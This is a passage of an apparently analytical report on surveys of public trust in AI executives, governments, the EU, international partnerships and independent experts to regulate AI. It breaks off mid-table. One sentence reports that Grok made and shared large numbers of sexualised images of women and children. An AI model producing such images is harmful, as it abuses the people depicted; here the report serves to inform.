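For *Americans on AI, in their own words* (2026), the consultancy Slingshot Strategies asked 1,087 American adults open-ended questions between 23 March and 3 April. It recorded and transcribed their spoken answers, then sorted them into categories. In one question, it quoted Musk's statements that AI is a "fundamental existential risk" and much more dangerous than nuclear warheads, and asked whether people trusted him to manage the risks.

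Many respondents accepted Musk's warning, but a majority did not trust him to manage the risk. Several pointed out, unprompted, that he was warning about AI while building it. A sizeable minority said his intelligence and track record made him better placed than most people to deal with the danger.

The minority who trusted Musk credited him with ability. Those who noticed the contradiction doubted something closer to his integrity, since a man who sells a product he believes could end civilisation seems not to act on his own principles. (He might answer that someone will build it regardless and he would rather it were him.) A warning can therefore make people more worried about AI without making them trust the person who gives it. People can check his claim about the danger against what other experts say, but to rely on him to manage it, they have to predict what he will do when safety costs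 him money.

The result deserves some caution. In Slingshot's write-up, the trust question follows one telling respondents that Grok had made and shared at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women and more than 23,000 of children. If the interviews followed the same order, people had just heard about a serious failure at Musk's company, which may have lowered their trust in him. The write-up also gives no percentage for the majority, and its size depends on how the analysts sorted spoken answers like "yes, but". Party loyalty must have played a part too. Slingshot reports that respondents' opinions of Grok depended less on the product than on how they already felt about its owner.

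Amodei has also warned the public about AI. In a post in August 2026, quoted by Common Dreams (2026), he called the public's negative view of AI "fundamentally a crisis of trust" with causes going back decades. He doubted that any publicity campaign would help and said that one of the few things that could was "actually curing cancer". A cure would be strong evidence of ability and some evidence of goodwill, but it would not establish honesty, because a drug company can make excellent medicines and still hide a side effect.

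### How much personal trust there is to study

People usually come to trust someone personally by dealing with them. Morning Consult found that Americans on balance trusted only themselves, their family members and their friends to use AI responsibly. They know AI executives only from the news, if at all, so the companies sometimes have a reputation that their leaders lack. Anthropic, for instance, placed high in the Axios Harris ranking at about the time when half of Americans did not know who ran it. Slingshot's respondents across party lines praised the company for refusing to drop its safeguards for the military. This goodwill may be real trust, but it is trust in an institution and doesn't require a famous founder.

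The ratings above also all come from the United States. When Lahiri compared American and European opinion, the only figures on named leaders came from the CNBC poll. The European surveys asked about AI itself, and in one result 84% of Europeans said that AI and robots need careful management. The CNBC list didn't include anyone who runs an AI company outside the United States. Amodei and Altman are probably less well known in Europe than in the United States, so a European poll that made people choose between "trust" and "don't trust" would exaggerate distrust even more. People in China or France may also see the founders of their own AI companies quite differently, for instance as national champions.

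Small samples are the main obstacle to finding out whether trust in a leader makes people less keen on independent oversight. Verasight found that 17% of Americans had a very favourable view of Musk, 7% of Huang, 6% of Altman and 5% of Amodei. In its sample of 2,000, that is about 336 strong admirers of Musk but only 94 of Amodei. A percentage based on 94 people has a margin of error of about ten points either way, so a researcher could miss a fairly large difference between them and everyone else. Including Amodei's mild admirers would increase the group to about 250 people and reduce the margin to six points, but mild approval is weak evidence of trust.

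Musk has enough admirers for a study, but most of them are Republicans, who may oppose regulation for other reasons. A researcher could compare Republicans who like him with Republicans who don't, but YouGov's January sample had 318 Republicans, and the 21% with an unfavourable view come to only about 67 people, too few to detect anything but a very large difference. A study would need several thousand respondents, or extra respondents from the relevant groups, and it would have to ask directly whether they trusted Musk to keep AI safe. Some people do trust AI leaders personally, but in the United States that trust is mostly in Musk, and it is hard to separate from party.

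## Do people trust their own government more than the companies?

In most countries that pollsters have compared, more people trust their own country to regulate AI than distrust it. Americans are an exception. They report less confidence in their government on AI than in the companies, but when a pollster asked who should have the final say in safety disputes, they chose the government three times as often as the companies.

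### Trust at home in 25 countries

*How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports on a Pew Research Center survey of 25 countries. Between 8 January and 26 April 2025, Pew surveyed 28,333 adults outside the United States, by phone in 13 countries, face to face in ten and through an online panel in Australia. In the last week of March, 3,605 Americans answered the same question about trust. Pew's results for India and Nigeria are more dependable than those of the KPMG survey of workers, because its face-to-face interviews there included people who are never online.

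Across 25 countries, a median of 55% of adults had a lot of trust or some trust in their own country to regulate AI effectively, and a median of 32% had little or no trust. Trust ranged from 89% in India to 22% in Greece. Distrust was more common than trust only in Greece, Italy, Argentina, Brazil and the United States.

Ipsos asked a similar question in 30 countries at about the same time, and Stanford HAI published the results by country. On average, 54% of people trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly. Trust was highest in Singapore, at 81%, and lowest in the United States, at 31%. The two surveys' averages almost match, but many of their figures for individual countries differ widely.

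| Country | Trust own country (Poushter and colleagues) | Little or no trust (Poushter and colleagues) | Trust own government (Ipsos, from Stanford HAI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 89% | 4% | 65% |
| Indonesia | 74% | 16% | 76% |
| Germany | 70% | 20% | 49% |
| Canada | 64% | 23% | 40% |
| United Kingdom | 57% | 30% | 39% |
| United States | 44% | 47% | 31% |
| Japan | 41% | 39% | 32% |
| Italy | 37% | 48% | 50% |
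| Argentina | 33% | 43% | 61% |
| Greece | 22% | 73% | not surveyed |

### Why the American figures differ

Pew's American fieldwork fell within Ipsos's, which ran from 21 March to 4 April, so a change in the news can't explain the 13-point gap between the two American figures. A more likely cause is that the surveys asked about different things. Ipsos asked about the government. Pew Research Center's *Topline questionnaire* (2025) shows that its question listed "countries and organizations", starting with the United States, China and the European Union, so Americans rated "the United States" and not its government. Someone who distrusts politicians may still trust America, with its courts, universities and engineers, to find a way to regulate AI. Seeing China on the same list may also have brought out some national loyalty. Stanford HAI describes both figures as trust in the government,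 which hides this difference.

Other Pew Research Center polls of Americans support this explanation. When Pew asked about "the U.S. government", 62% had little or no confidence in it to regulate AI effectively in 2024, and 67% did in February 2026. When it asked about the country instead of the government, in March 2025, only 47% gave the equivalent answers. Another 9% were unsure, but counting all of them as distrustful would raise the total only to 56%.

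The answer options probably contributed too. Only 8% of Americans had "a lot" of trust in their country to regulate AI, while 37% had "some". Ipsos asked people whether they agreed that they trusted their government, and a person with some trust could answer either way. If a third of that 37% had disagreed, the American figure would have been about 33%, close to what Ipsos found. The wording also differed, since one poll asked about regulating effectively and the other about regulating responsibly. A government might regulate effectively but not responsibly, for instance by using AI rules to punish its critics.

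The difference in wording explains less in some other countries. Ipsos found less trust than Pew in 14 of the 21 countries that both surveyed, as we would expect if people think better of their country than of its government. But it found more trust in six, including all three Latin American countries in Pew's survey, with a difference of 28 points in Argentina. Ipsos works mainly online, and people who spend a lot of time online tend to be more excited about AI and more trusting of regulators. That can't be the whole reason, because even among Argentines who were more excited than concerned about AI, only 47% told Pew's interviewers that they trusted their country to regulate it. Some Argentines may trust their current government more than the country's institutions, or people there may be more inclined to agree with a pollster's statement. A country's exact place in either ranking therefore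 means little. Findings that appear in both surveys are more reliable, such as high trust in Indonesia and below-average trust in the United States and Japan.

### What could explain the gaps between countries

National income is a poor explanation for differences in trust between countries. Output per person is about $86,000 a year in the United States and $2,200 in Kenya, but Kenyans were ten percentage points more likely than Americans to trust their country to regulate AI. Poushter and colleagues found that people in richer countries had heard more about AI, with a correlation of 0.81 between output per person and the share who had heard a lot. But across the 25 countries, that share had almost no relationship with trust in one's own country (a correlation of about −0.1).

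Party loyalty matters more, but it mainly explains differences within countries. In most of the 25 countries, people who supported the governing party were more likely than others to trust their country to regulate AI. Party loyalty can't explain a figure as high as India's, though. Prime Minister Narendra Modi's party won about 37% of the vote in the 2024 election, so more than half of the Indians who trusted their country on AI must have voted for another party or not voted. It can't explain the low American figure either, because even among Republicans, whose party held the White House, only 54% trusted the United States, about the same as the international median.

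Another possibility is that people in some countries hesitate to criticise the state to a stranger. Pew interviewed people in person in ten countries, including India and Turkey, where this might matter most. But median trust was 57% in those ten countries and 55% in the 13 where Pew interviewed by phone, so interviewing in person did not raise trust in general. Ipsos, which interviewed mostly online, found trust 24 points lower than Pew did in both India and Canada. Indians might speak more freely online, but few Canadians fear their government, so the gap in India may have another cause.

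People in a particular country may still be answering cautiously, so Singapore's first place in the Ipsos ranking deserves some suspicion. Pollsters could check with a list experiment, which asks people how many statements on a list they agree with but not which ones. Half the sample sees one extra statement, about trusting the government, and the difference between the two groups' average counts estimates the share of people who agree with it.

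The best explanation may be that most people have no opinion about AI regulation as such and answer from their general feeling about their country. The clearest evidence comes from India, where only 46% of people said they had heard or read at least a little about AI, yet 71% had a lot of trust in their country to regulate it. So at least a quarter of the population had a lot of trust in India to regulate something they did not report having heard of, though the interviewers had briefly explained what AI was.

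Greece appears to be the reverse case. Greeks trusted the EU more than their own country on AI (38% against 22%), even though most of the AI rules that Greece applies come from the EU. This points to doubts about the Greek state in particular. In the United States, general trust in government is close to the lowest point in nearly seven decades of polling, according to Pew Research Center's *Do people trust China, the U.S. or the EU to regulate AI?*

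In 19 countries, people who were more excited than concerned about AI were more likely to trust their country to regulate it. The gap was widest in Greece, at 51% compared with 16%. Enthusiasts may expect regulation to be easy, or people who trust their government may worry less about AI because they expect the government to step in.

### American confidence follows the White House

In 2024, when Joe Biden was president, 70% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively. By February 2026, a year into President Trump's second term, this had changed to 61% of Republicans and 74% of Democrats, according to Pew Research Center. Democrats had become the more sceptical party, and because they lost more confidence than Republicans gained, overall scepticism rose by five points.

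Party loyalty is the obvious explanation, but policy also changed with the president. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI safety on his first day back in office, so a Democrat who had valued the order had good reason to lose confidence, whatever she thought of Trump. The shift among Republicans is harder to explain by policy. They became more confident that the government would regulate effectively while it was removing rules, which suggests loyalty unless they think light regulation is more effective.

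Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) tested whether naming a politician changes support for an AI policy. Respondents read a proposal to make AI companies hand over half their stock to a publicly owned fund. A random half read that it came from Senator Bernie Sanders, a left-wing independent, and the other half that it came from "a Senator". Support was 64% with his name and 69% without it. Among Republicans, it was 48% with his name and 59% without it, according to the company's own analysis, *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026). If a third of the sample were Republicans, the margin of error on that 11-point gap would be about ten points, so the effect is only just distinguishable from chance. Still, party loyalty can apparently change what people think of an AI policy even when the policy stays the same.

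In a poll published in October 2026 by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, 67% of American adults disapproved of Trump's handling of AI. Democrats and people who lean towards them make up no more than about half of the population, so at least a third of everyone else must have disapproved too. But few Americans thought either party had an advantage in handling AI, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), a reprint of the Associated Press report.

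### Choosing between the two

Ipsos' *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands* concluded from its 30-country survey that people were more likely to trust governments than businesses on AI. In the survey, 54% trusted their government to regulate AI, and 48% trusted that companies using AI would protect their data. This is weak support, because the gap is only six points and the questions were about different tasks. The American polls below compare the two more directly, but their results differ on which is trusted more.

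A February 2026 Pew Research Center poll found that more Americans doubted the government (67%) than the companies (59%). The gap was eight or nine points in each party. In 2024, Democrats were the exception, with more doubting the companies (59%) than the government (54%). But Pew asked about a different task for the government than for the companies.

*The AI Trust Report* (Laughlin, 2026) described a Morning Consult survey that asked 1,048 American adults on 6 May whether they trusted each of 16 people and institutions to use AI responsibly. Each score is the share who trusted them minus the share who did not. AI companies scored −14, state and local government −22, and the federal government −28, the lowest score on the list, just below Hollywood. The companies' score was +11 among people earning at least $100,000 and −22 among those earning less than $50,000.

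Respondents thinking about the government's *use* of AI may picture surveillance, drones or a computer that wrongly stops someone's benefits. They could reasonably think that AI companies handle the technology better than the government does and still not want the companies to decide which models are safe to sell. Morning Consult's ranking is therefore weak evidence about who people think should regulate AI.

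Verasight asked about that decision more directly in a survey of 1,690 adults on 18 and 19 June 2026, while Anthropic and the government were publicly arguing over the safety of a new model. Asked whom they trusted more to determine whether the model was safe, 30% chose the government, 14% chose Anthropic, and 56% said they didn't know enough about the situation. Verasight also asked who should generally have the final say when the government and AI companies disagree about safety, and 49% chose the government, 15% chose the companies, and 35% were unsure.

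| Poll | Task | Government | Companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, February 2026 | Government to regulate AI effectively, companies to develop and use it responsibly | 67% little or no confidence | 59% little or no confidence |
| Laughlin, May 2026 | Use AI responsibly | −28 net trust | −14 net trust |
| Verasight, June 2026 | Determine whether a disputed model is safe | 30% | 14% (Anthropic) |
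| Verasight, June 2026 | Have the final say in safety disputes | 49% | 15% |

The government does better in the last two rows, where the task is to judge a product that a company wants to sell. Verasight's respondents had doubts about the companies' motives in such cases. Only 9% thought the rules AI companies had proposed for their own industry were mainly meant to protect the public, while 43% thought they were mainly meant to benefit the companies and 15% saw an equal mix of motives.

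The question about the final say included an argument for the companies, that they understand the technology better than regulators, but none for the government. If anything, this should have helped the companies, which makes the result more convincing. But respondents could choose only between the government and the companies, so some may have picked the government because no independent body was listed.

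Democrats and Republicans differed much less on the general question than on the dispute over one model. In that dispute, Republicans preferred the government to Anthropic by 38% to 9%, a wider margin than in the public as a whole, as might be expected given the company's quarrels with the Trump administration. But 53% of Democrats and 52% of Republicans wanted the government to have the final say in disputes generally. Four months earlier, Democrats had been 13 points more sceptical than Republicans about the government's ability to regulate AI. Many Democrats seem to have been thinking of the current administration when they answered that earlier question, but of government as an institution when asked who should have the final say.

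### Wanting rules from a government one doubts

Many Americans must doubt the government as a regulator of AI and still want it to have power over AI companies. Verasight also asked whether the federal government should have the power to stop a company from releasing an AI system that turns out to be risky, and 81% were in favour, including 83% of Democrats and 80% of Republicans. If 67% of the same population have little confidence in the government as a regulator of AI, at least 48% of Americans hold both views (67 + 81 − 100). The real overlap could be somewhat smaller, because the question had no "not sure" option and the 81% will include some people without a view. The two polls were also four months apart.

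People can doubt that the government will regulate AI well and still want it to regulate. In the Associated Press poll, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control, although most of the public disapproved of what the president was doing about AI. A Utah teacher quoted by Fortune complained that the government was letting the companies do whatever they wanted. Someone like her has little confidence in the government as a regulator because she wants it to regulate more.

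In a survey of all 50 states that Stanford HAI reproduced, 41% of Americans thought federal regulation of AI would not go far enough, and 27% thought it would go too far. In some states, more than a third of respondents weren't sure. People who fear too little regulation and people who fear too much may both tell pollsters that they have no confidence in the government, so a low rating alone doesn't show whether someone wants more rules or fewer.

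People may also doubt the government for different reasons than they doubt the companies. A voter may doubt the ability of federal agencies because they seem slow and short of engineers, but doubt the integrity of an AI company because it might hide a dangerous flaw to protect its sales. Congress could pay for better staff at the agencies, but that wouldn't make the company more willing to report the flaw. This voter could give both low trust ratings and still prefer that the government judge whether AI is safe. Many people doubt the government's motives too, especially when the party they oppose is in power.

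The power to block a release also requires less trust than most other powers. If a government blocks a safe model by mistake, the main harms are delay and lost sales, which the 64% of adults in the Associated Press poll who thought AI was developing too fast would probably consider minor. Clearing a dangerous model by mistake does much more harm, but without a federal check, the company could have released the model anyway. This argument is weaker for people who fear that a president would use the power against companies he dislikes, and Anthropic's dispute with the Trump administration makes that a realistic worry.

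Low trust is a bigger problem when the government declares a model safe than when it blocks one. The government can stop a release even if few people believe its reasons, but its approval reassures only those who trust the official who gives it. By the February 2026 figures, that approval would not reassure most Americans, including about three quarters of Democrats. This may partly explain why 89% of Verasight's respondents also wanted independent evaluators to review the most powerful systems before release, a larger share than wanted the government to have the power to block them.

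## Do people prefer international bodies and independent experts?

Verasight's respondents could give the final say on AI safety only to the government or the companies. When pollsters offer more choices, independent experts usually beat both, often by a wide margin. International bodies also do well, but their lead over national ones is small, and it shrinks when pollsters mention giving up national control.

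### Trust in the EU, the United States and China

The European Union is a good test of trust in international bodies because it is well known and its AI Act already binds companies. In Pew Research Center's *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI*, a median of 53% across 25 countries trusted the EU to regulate AI effectively, and 34% did not. For the United States, 37% did and 48% did not. For China, 27% did and 60% did not. Trust in the EU was almost as high as people's trust in their own countries, which had a median of 55% in the same survey.

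Many people outside the EU also trusted it. A median of 54% trusted the EU in the nine member countries that Pew surveyed, compared with 48% in the other countries. About seven in ten Germans and Dutch people trusted it, compared with about four in ten Greeks and Italians. Outside the EU, majorities trusted it in Nigeria, Kenya, Indonesia, Australia and Canada, but no more than about a third did in Mexico, Argentina and Brazil. Americans were about as likely to trust the EU as their own country, with 43% trusting the EU and 40% not.

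At least six in ten people in Nigeria, Israel, India and Kenya trusted the United States, while most of Europe did not. Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa and Indonesia were the only countries where more people trusted China than distrusted it. Just 13% of Americans and 7% of Japanese people trusted China. The table shows some of the gaps between groups.

| Regulator | Country | More trusting group | Less trusting group |
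|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Poland | Favourable view of the EU: 61% | Unfavourable view: 17% |
| EU | Netherlands | Left: 85% | Right: 61% |
| EU | Germany | Non-supporters of the right-wing populist party AfD: 78% | AfD supporters: 43% |
| EU | United Kingdom | Education beyond secondary school: 67% | Less education: 49% |
| United States | Australia | Right: 53% | Left: 15% |
| United States | Brazil | Mainly excited about AI: 58% | Mainly concerned: 30% |
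| China | Spain | Aged under 35: 54% | Aged 50 or over: 21% |

The political side that trusts the EU more trusts the United States less, so a general difference in trust in regulators can't explain the gaps between left and right. People seem to be judging the country or bloc itself. In Turkey, 57% of those who liked the United States trusted it to regulate AI, compared with 12% of those who disliked it, and the figures for China were 55% and 21%. Few of these people are likely to have compared American and Chinese AI rules. The age gap in trust in China is partly due to older people in several countries being more often unsure.

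### Who should run advanced AI?

In *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026) of RAND, an American research institute, asked about kinds of organisation so that feelings about particular world powers would not influence the answers. RAND surveyed 2,000 US adults in March and April 2025. Respondents first rated how important it was that a responsible body monitor and oversee the most capable AI systems. 78% gave a rating of 6 or more out of 10, and 48% gave a 10.

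The researchers then asked whom people would trust most to "manage and operate" increasingly capable AI systems. The options were the US government, a foreign government, private firms, a public-private partnership, a multinational partnership, no oversight, and "none of the above", which was the most common answer. Among the other respondents, more than half chose one of the two partnerships, and each partnership was chosen more often than private firms or the US government.

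But operating a system is different from overseeing it, just as an airline operates planes but an aviation authority decides whether they are fit to fly. Someone who wants Google to run its own models under strict government inspection would have to answer "private firms", which could be mistaken for support for self-regulation. Sargent and colleagues chose the wording because they thought people would find it easier to picture who runs AI than how governance works, and because many proposals would restrict who may run the strongest models. Their results are therefore good evidence about who Americans want to run AI, but weaker evidence about who they want to oversee it.

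The researchers treated "none of the above" as no opinion. Some respondents probably did mean that, but others may have rejected every option. In the Bryson Gillette poll about six months later, one in five adults trusted nobody for guidance on AI safety, and 30% thought superhuman AI should never be developed. Someone with either view could reasonably refuse to name an operator. "Multinational partnership" is also ambiguous, since people often call a large company a multinational, and some respondents may have pictured a consortium of firms.

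People who rated monitoring as more important were more likely to favour a multinational partnership. Compared with someone who rated its importance at 5, someone who rated it at 10 had an estimated 2.8 times the odds of choosing a multinational partnership over "none of the above". Their odds of choosing the US government over "none of the above" were 1.7 times as high, while their odds of choosing private firms were about 40% lower. This suggests that the multinational option appealed to people who cared about oversight because they saw it as a check on AI, and not just because it sounded good.

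People who worried more about Chinese leadership in AI were more likely to choose the US government or private firms, but no more likely to choose a multinational partnership.

### What Americans would give up for cooperation

Most Americans want their country to lead in AI, and many also want it to work with others. In the RAND survey, 72% rated American leadership at 6 or more out of 10. Vigers and Lall's *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* reports a similar mix from a 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank concerned with America's technological rivalry with China. Of those surveyed, 79% thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries, while 42% wanted to develop AI with a broad coalition of allies and friendly countries, 19% with a few of the closest allies, and 14% alone.

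These views are compatible if the partners are allies and America stays ahead. Americans are less supportive of an international regulator that would include China and could overrule Washington. Between 29 January and 4 February 2026, Fathom, a non-profit that works on AI governance, asked people to choose between goals that might conflict. Support for international cooperation fell from 47% to 34% when it would require the United States to cede control, according to Axios' *Americans want AI guardrails but resist key trade-offs, survey finds* (2026).

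Fathom's *AI Governance* reports that some 83% of respondents to the same survey supported slowing the development of artificial general intelligence (AI able to match people at most mental work) until its risks are better understood. When asked to choose between international coordination on this technology and full American control of it, 49% chose coordination and 41% chose control. Republicans were the only group that preferred control. In the Gallup survey, 58% of Democrats and 30% of Republicans chose the broad coalition, though more Republicans favored working with allies of some kind than acting alone.

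### Choosing between invented rules

The conjoint experiment by Lundgren and Tallberg shows how much weight people in other countries give to international rules. In December 2025, 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States compared invented proposals for regulating AI. Each proposal had three features with two possible versions:

- its purpose, either people's safety or technological innovation;
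- who would develop the rules, either government authorities or technology firms;
- where the rules would apply, either nationally or internationally.

This gives eight possible proposals. Each respondent compared nine pairs, three each on AI in the workplace, in policing and in warfare. Before each set, respondents read a short description of the benefits and risks of AI in that area. No pair contained two identical proposals.

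A proposal's purpose affected people's choices most. They picked proposals aimed at safety about 12 percentage points more often than those aimed at innovation (roughly 56% to 44%). They also picked government rules over company rules, and international rules over national ones, by about three points each.

We can also use the estimates to predict how often people would pick each complete proposal. The baseline is 43.7%, for national government rules to promote innovation. Making safety the goal adds 12.5 percentage points, making the rules international adds 2.9, and having companies write them subtracts 2.9. The most popular proposal, international government rules for safety, gets about 59%, and the least popular, national company rules for innovation, gets about 41%. National company rules for safety get 53%, against 47% for international government rules for innovation. On average, people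 cared more about what the rules were for than about who wrote them.

The averages hide large differences between countries. The table shows each preference in percentage points, and a minus sign means people preferred the opposite.

| Country | Safety over innovation | Government over firms | International over national |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 22.2 | 5.2 | 3.4 |
| Germany | 21.0 | 5.7 | 4.2 |
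| United States | 16.8 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| South Africa | 14.2 | −3.0 | 7.0 |
| Brazil | 9.3 | −2.6 | 4.6 |
| India | 3.0 | 1.6 | 5.4 |
| China | 1.3 | 10.5 | −4.0 |

Five of these 21 figures could easily be due to chance: those for safety in China and India, government in India and South Africa, and international rules in the United States. Brazilians slightly preferred rules made by firms. Chinese respondents had the strongest preference for government and were the only ones who clearly preferred national rules.

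Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people in Brazil and South Africa are more open to company rules because their states are less well equipped to regulate complex technology, and that people in the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, have less reason to share control. Both explanations are plausible, but with only seven countries to compare, many others are possible. The American result may also be an average of two opposing camps, which would be consistent with the party split Fathom found. In China, people may hesitate to tell a survey company that they would rather have foreigners involved in making the rules.

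The preference for international rules was strongest for warfare, at 5.0 points, compared with 2.2 for the workplace and 1.6 for policing. This makes sense because one country's rules on military AI do little good if its enemies have none, while a city can limit facial recognition by its own police without anyone else's help.

The preference for government rules was much less settled. Compared with the first set of questions people saw, it was about four points stronger in the second set and about three points stronger in the third. Since the overall preference was only about three points, it must have been close to zero in the first set. Respondents may have formed their views as they answered, or grown tired and started using a rule of thumb. Either way, few seem to have started with a firm view on who should write AI rules.

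### Independent experts

That experiment did not include independent experts, but American polls often do. According to Fathom, 71% of Americans in early 2026 trusted independent experts to govern AI, compared with 61% for tech companies, 51% for federal agencies and 37% for elected officials.

The order is more reliable than the levels. About five months earlier, Fathom's *Rising AI Use, Rising Calls for Action* (2025) reported trust of 56% for experts, 50% for tech companies and 42% for federal agencies. The later figures are 9 to 15 points higher. But Pew found no overall change in confidence in AI companies between 2024 and February 2026, so a change in Fathom's question or sample is a more likely cause than a sudden rise in trust. If Fathom left out "don't know" answers in 2026 but not in 2025, that would explain at most about half of the increase.

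Fathom also has an interest in the result, since it promotes private bodies that would check AI systems and certify them as safe. Its 2025 questionnaire described the experts as including people "from groups representing the public interest", a friendlier description than it gave the companies or agencies.

Gallup's results point the same way, though, for the specific job of testing AI systems for safety before release. In its survey, 72% wanted independent experts to do the testing, 48% wanted the government to do it, and 37% wanted each company to do it. These figures add up to 157%, so many people chose more than one. At least 20% wanted both the experts and the government to test (72 + 48 − 100), so support for experts doesn't necessarily mean opposition to government testing.

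| Poll | Question | Independent experts | Companies | Government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fathom, August–September 2025 | Whom people trust to ensure proper guardrails | 56% | 50% | 42% (federal agencies) |
| Fathom, January–February 2026 | Whom people trust to govern AI | 71% | 61% | 51% (federal agencies) |
| Vigers and Lall, 2025 | Who should test AI before release | 72% | 37% (each company) | 48% |

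When Gallup asked who should write the rules, 54% chose the government, 53% chose companies working together, and only 16% wanted each company to write its own. Many people seem willing to let companies write shared rules but not judge their own products. This distinction is sensible because companies have the technical knowledge needed to write good rules, but a company that tests its own model benefits when the model passes.

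Support for independent checks also holds up when a question mentions a drawback. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 86% of Americans supported independent safety standards even if they slowed AI development, and only 9% opposed them. The interviews took place between 24 and 27 September 2026, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026). On 29 September, President Trump announced a deal in which AI companies agreed to voluntary measures, including safety assessments by third parties. The standards that the public backed in the poll were stronger, because companies would have to meet them.

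The burden in that question would fall mainly on companies, and many Americans want slower development anyway. In the same poll, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until its safety can be evaluated, and 47% wanted them to slow down. Giving control to an international body would burden the country itself, which may be why the idea lost so many supporters in Fathom's survey. Asking whether independent experts should be able to overrule an elected government would be a harder test of their support.

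The word "independent" may also add less support than it seems to. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports the same support (89%) for making companies publish their safety tests as for independent review. Almost any reasonable safety requirement is this popular, so these figures can't show that people want outsiders to do the checking. Gallup's question is better evidence for that, because people could choose the government or the companies instead.

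### Does it help to have no record?

Almost none of these questions named a body. Gallup did not tell respondents who the independent experts were, who would pay them or who could fire them. These bodies may be popular partly because they don't exist yet and so have no scandals for people to hold against them.

Fathom's 2025 survey offers some support for this. Only 22% trusted independent experts a lot, barely more than the 20% for tech companies. The experts led mainly because fewer people distrusted them. 11% did not trust them at all, compared with 20% for the companies and 24% for federal agencies. Another 12% were unsure about the experts, compared with 8% for each of the others. This would fit with many people having no reason to object to the experts but no strong reason to trust them.

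The conjoint experiment described international rules as agreed "by many countries" and named no organisation. People with more confidence in the United Nations were only slightly keener on international rules than people with less. A general belief in cooperation mattered more. People who thought their country should work with others even if it lost some sovereignty clearly preferred international rules, while those who disagreed had almost no preference. This too suggests that people were endorsing the idea of cooperation, which doesn't tell us whether they would trust the organisation that had to run it.

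The 2018 survey by Zhang and Dafoe also suggests that obscurity can help, since Americans trusted the little-known Partnership on AI more than the United Nations and the federal government. But they trusted the military, which they know very well, almost as much as university researchers. An organization's record seems to reduce trust in it only if people dislike what it has done.

The Bryson Gillette poll also counts against the idea that people favour these bodies out of ignorance. It scored people on how accurately they judged what AI can already do. High scorers most often wanted international scientific organisations to decide about advanced AI, followed by independent ones. Low scorers put the tech companies first. If vague labels appealed mainly to people who know little, we would expect the opposite pattern. However, the scores measure knowledge of AI, not of regulators, and the low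 scorers were only 15% of the sample, about 300 people.

One of two other explanations for the experts' lead is that people choose them because they distrust the alternatives, whatever the experts' own merits. Brookings' *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance*, a review of earlier surveys, concluded that people trust neither tech companies nor governments to regulate AI effectively on their own. But distrust of the alternatives can't fully explain the experts' lead in Fathom's 2026 survey, because majorities there trusted the companies and the federal agencies too, and still trusted the experts more.

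The other explanation is that the label describes real advantages. In Mayer and colleagues' terms, an expert has ability, and someone independent of the companies has less reason to compromise their integrity for sales. People can sensibly prefer such a person without knowing who it is, just as they can prefer a surgeon who isn't paid by the operation. But the question is also easy to agree with because its wording assumes that the experts are competent and free of pressure. With a real organisation, people would have to judge both for themselves.

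Trust in a named body depends on what people think of it, as with the EU in Poland. Trust in American agencies is especially vulnerable to politics. AP-NORC (2026) found that the share of Republicans with at least moderate trust in information from federal agencies rose from 26% in 2024 to 49% in 2026, while the Democratic share fell from 72% to 41%. The president changed over that period, while the agencies' subjects, such as inflation and health care, stayed the same.

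Trust in independent experts has so far differed little by party. In Fathom's 2025 survey, 59% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans trusted them, while the gap between the parties on federal agencies was ten points. An AI testing body whose head the president could appoint and dismiss would probably lose this bipartisan trust, because supporters of the other party would have the same reason to doubt it as to doubt any other agency.

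## Do people who trust AI companies want less regulation?

Americans who trust AI companies are less keen than others on slowing AI down, and somewhat less keen on banning its most advanced forms, but that does not mean they want no rules. The results of two studies of the link between trust and regulation seem to conflict, but one measured support for slowing or banning AI, and the other agreement that AI needs regulation at all.

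### Trust and support for slowing AI

*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) analysed an online survey of 1,099 American adults conducted from May to July 2023. The sample matched the census on age, gender, education, income, ethnicity and region.

Three questions measured trust in the companies. People rated how much they trusted companies as one part of AI systems. They also said whether they trusted the creators of large language models, such as OpenAI, to put safety over profits, and whether they trusted an AI's creators to control all its current and future versions. The profits question concerns integrity and goodwill, and the control question concerns ability. The average score was 3.34 on a scale from 1 to 7, below the midpoint of 4.

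The researchers also used three statements to measure support for slowing AI, which averaged 4.79. Two statements favoured campaigns or regulation to slow AI development, and one, scored in reverse, opposed such regulation. Support for bans on AI smarter than humans, data centres large enough to train such AI, and robots or AIs that can feel averaged 4.71.

Bullock and colleagues then used regression to estimate how support differed between people who trusted AI companies to different degrees but were alike in the other respects measured, including trust in government, trust in AI technology such as chatbots, age, politics and how often they came across AI. For each extra standard deviation (SD) of trust in AI companies, support for slowing AI was 0.27 SD lower. An SD measures how widely answers spread around the average.

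### How big is that difference?

People with average trust in AI companies (3.34 out of 7) score 4.79 on support for slowing AI down. People whose trust is one SD (1.83 points) higher, at 5.17, score about 4.37, which is still on the side of slowing down. The difference of about 0.42 points is 0.27 SD of support (0.27 × 1.56). Support would fall to the midpoint at a trust score of about 6.8.

But that calculation compares people with the same level of trust in the government and the same level of trust in the technology. In practice, someone who trusts OpenAI usually trusts chatbots too (the correlation between the two kinds of trust was 0.67). The simple correlation between company trust and support for slowing AI is a better guide to whether people who trust AI companies want less regulation. It was −0.41, meaning support was 0.64 points lower for each SD of trust. At that rate, support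 would reach the midpoint at a trust score of about 5.6, so the most trusting Americans were probably neutral or mildly opposed to a slowdown.

The table converts the regression results into points on the 7-point scale. Each figure is the change in support associated with a one-SD increase in trust or perceived risk.

| One SD more of | Slowing AI | Slowing AI, with perceived risk held equal | Banning advanced AI | Banning advanced AI, with perceived risk held equal |
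|---|---|---|---|---|
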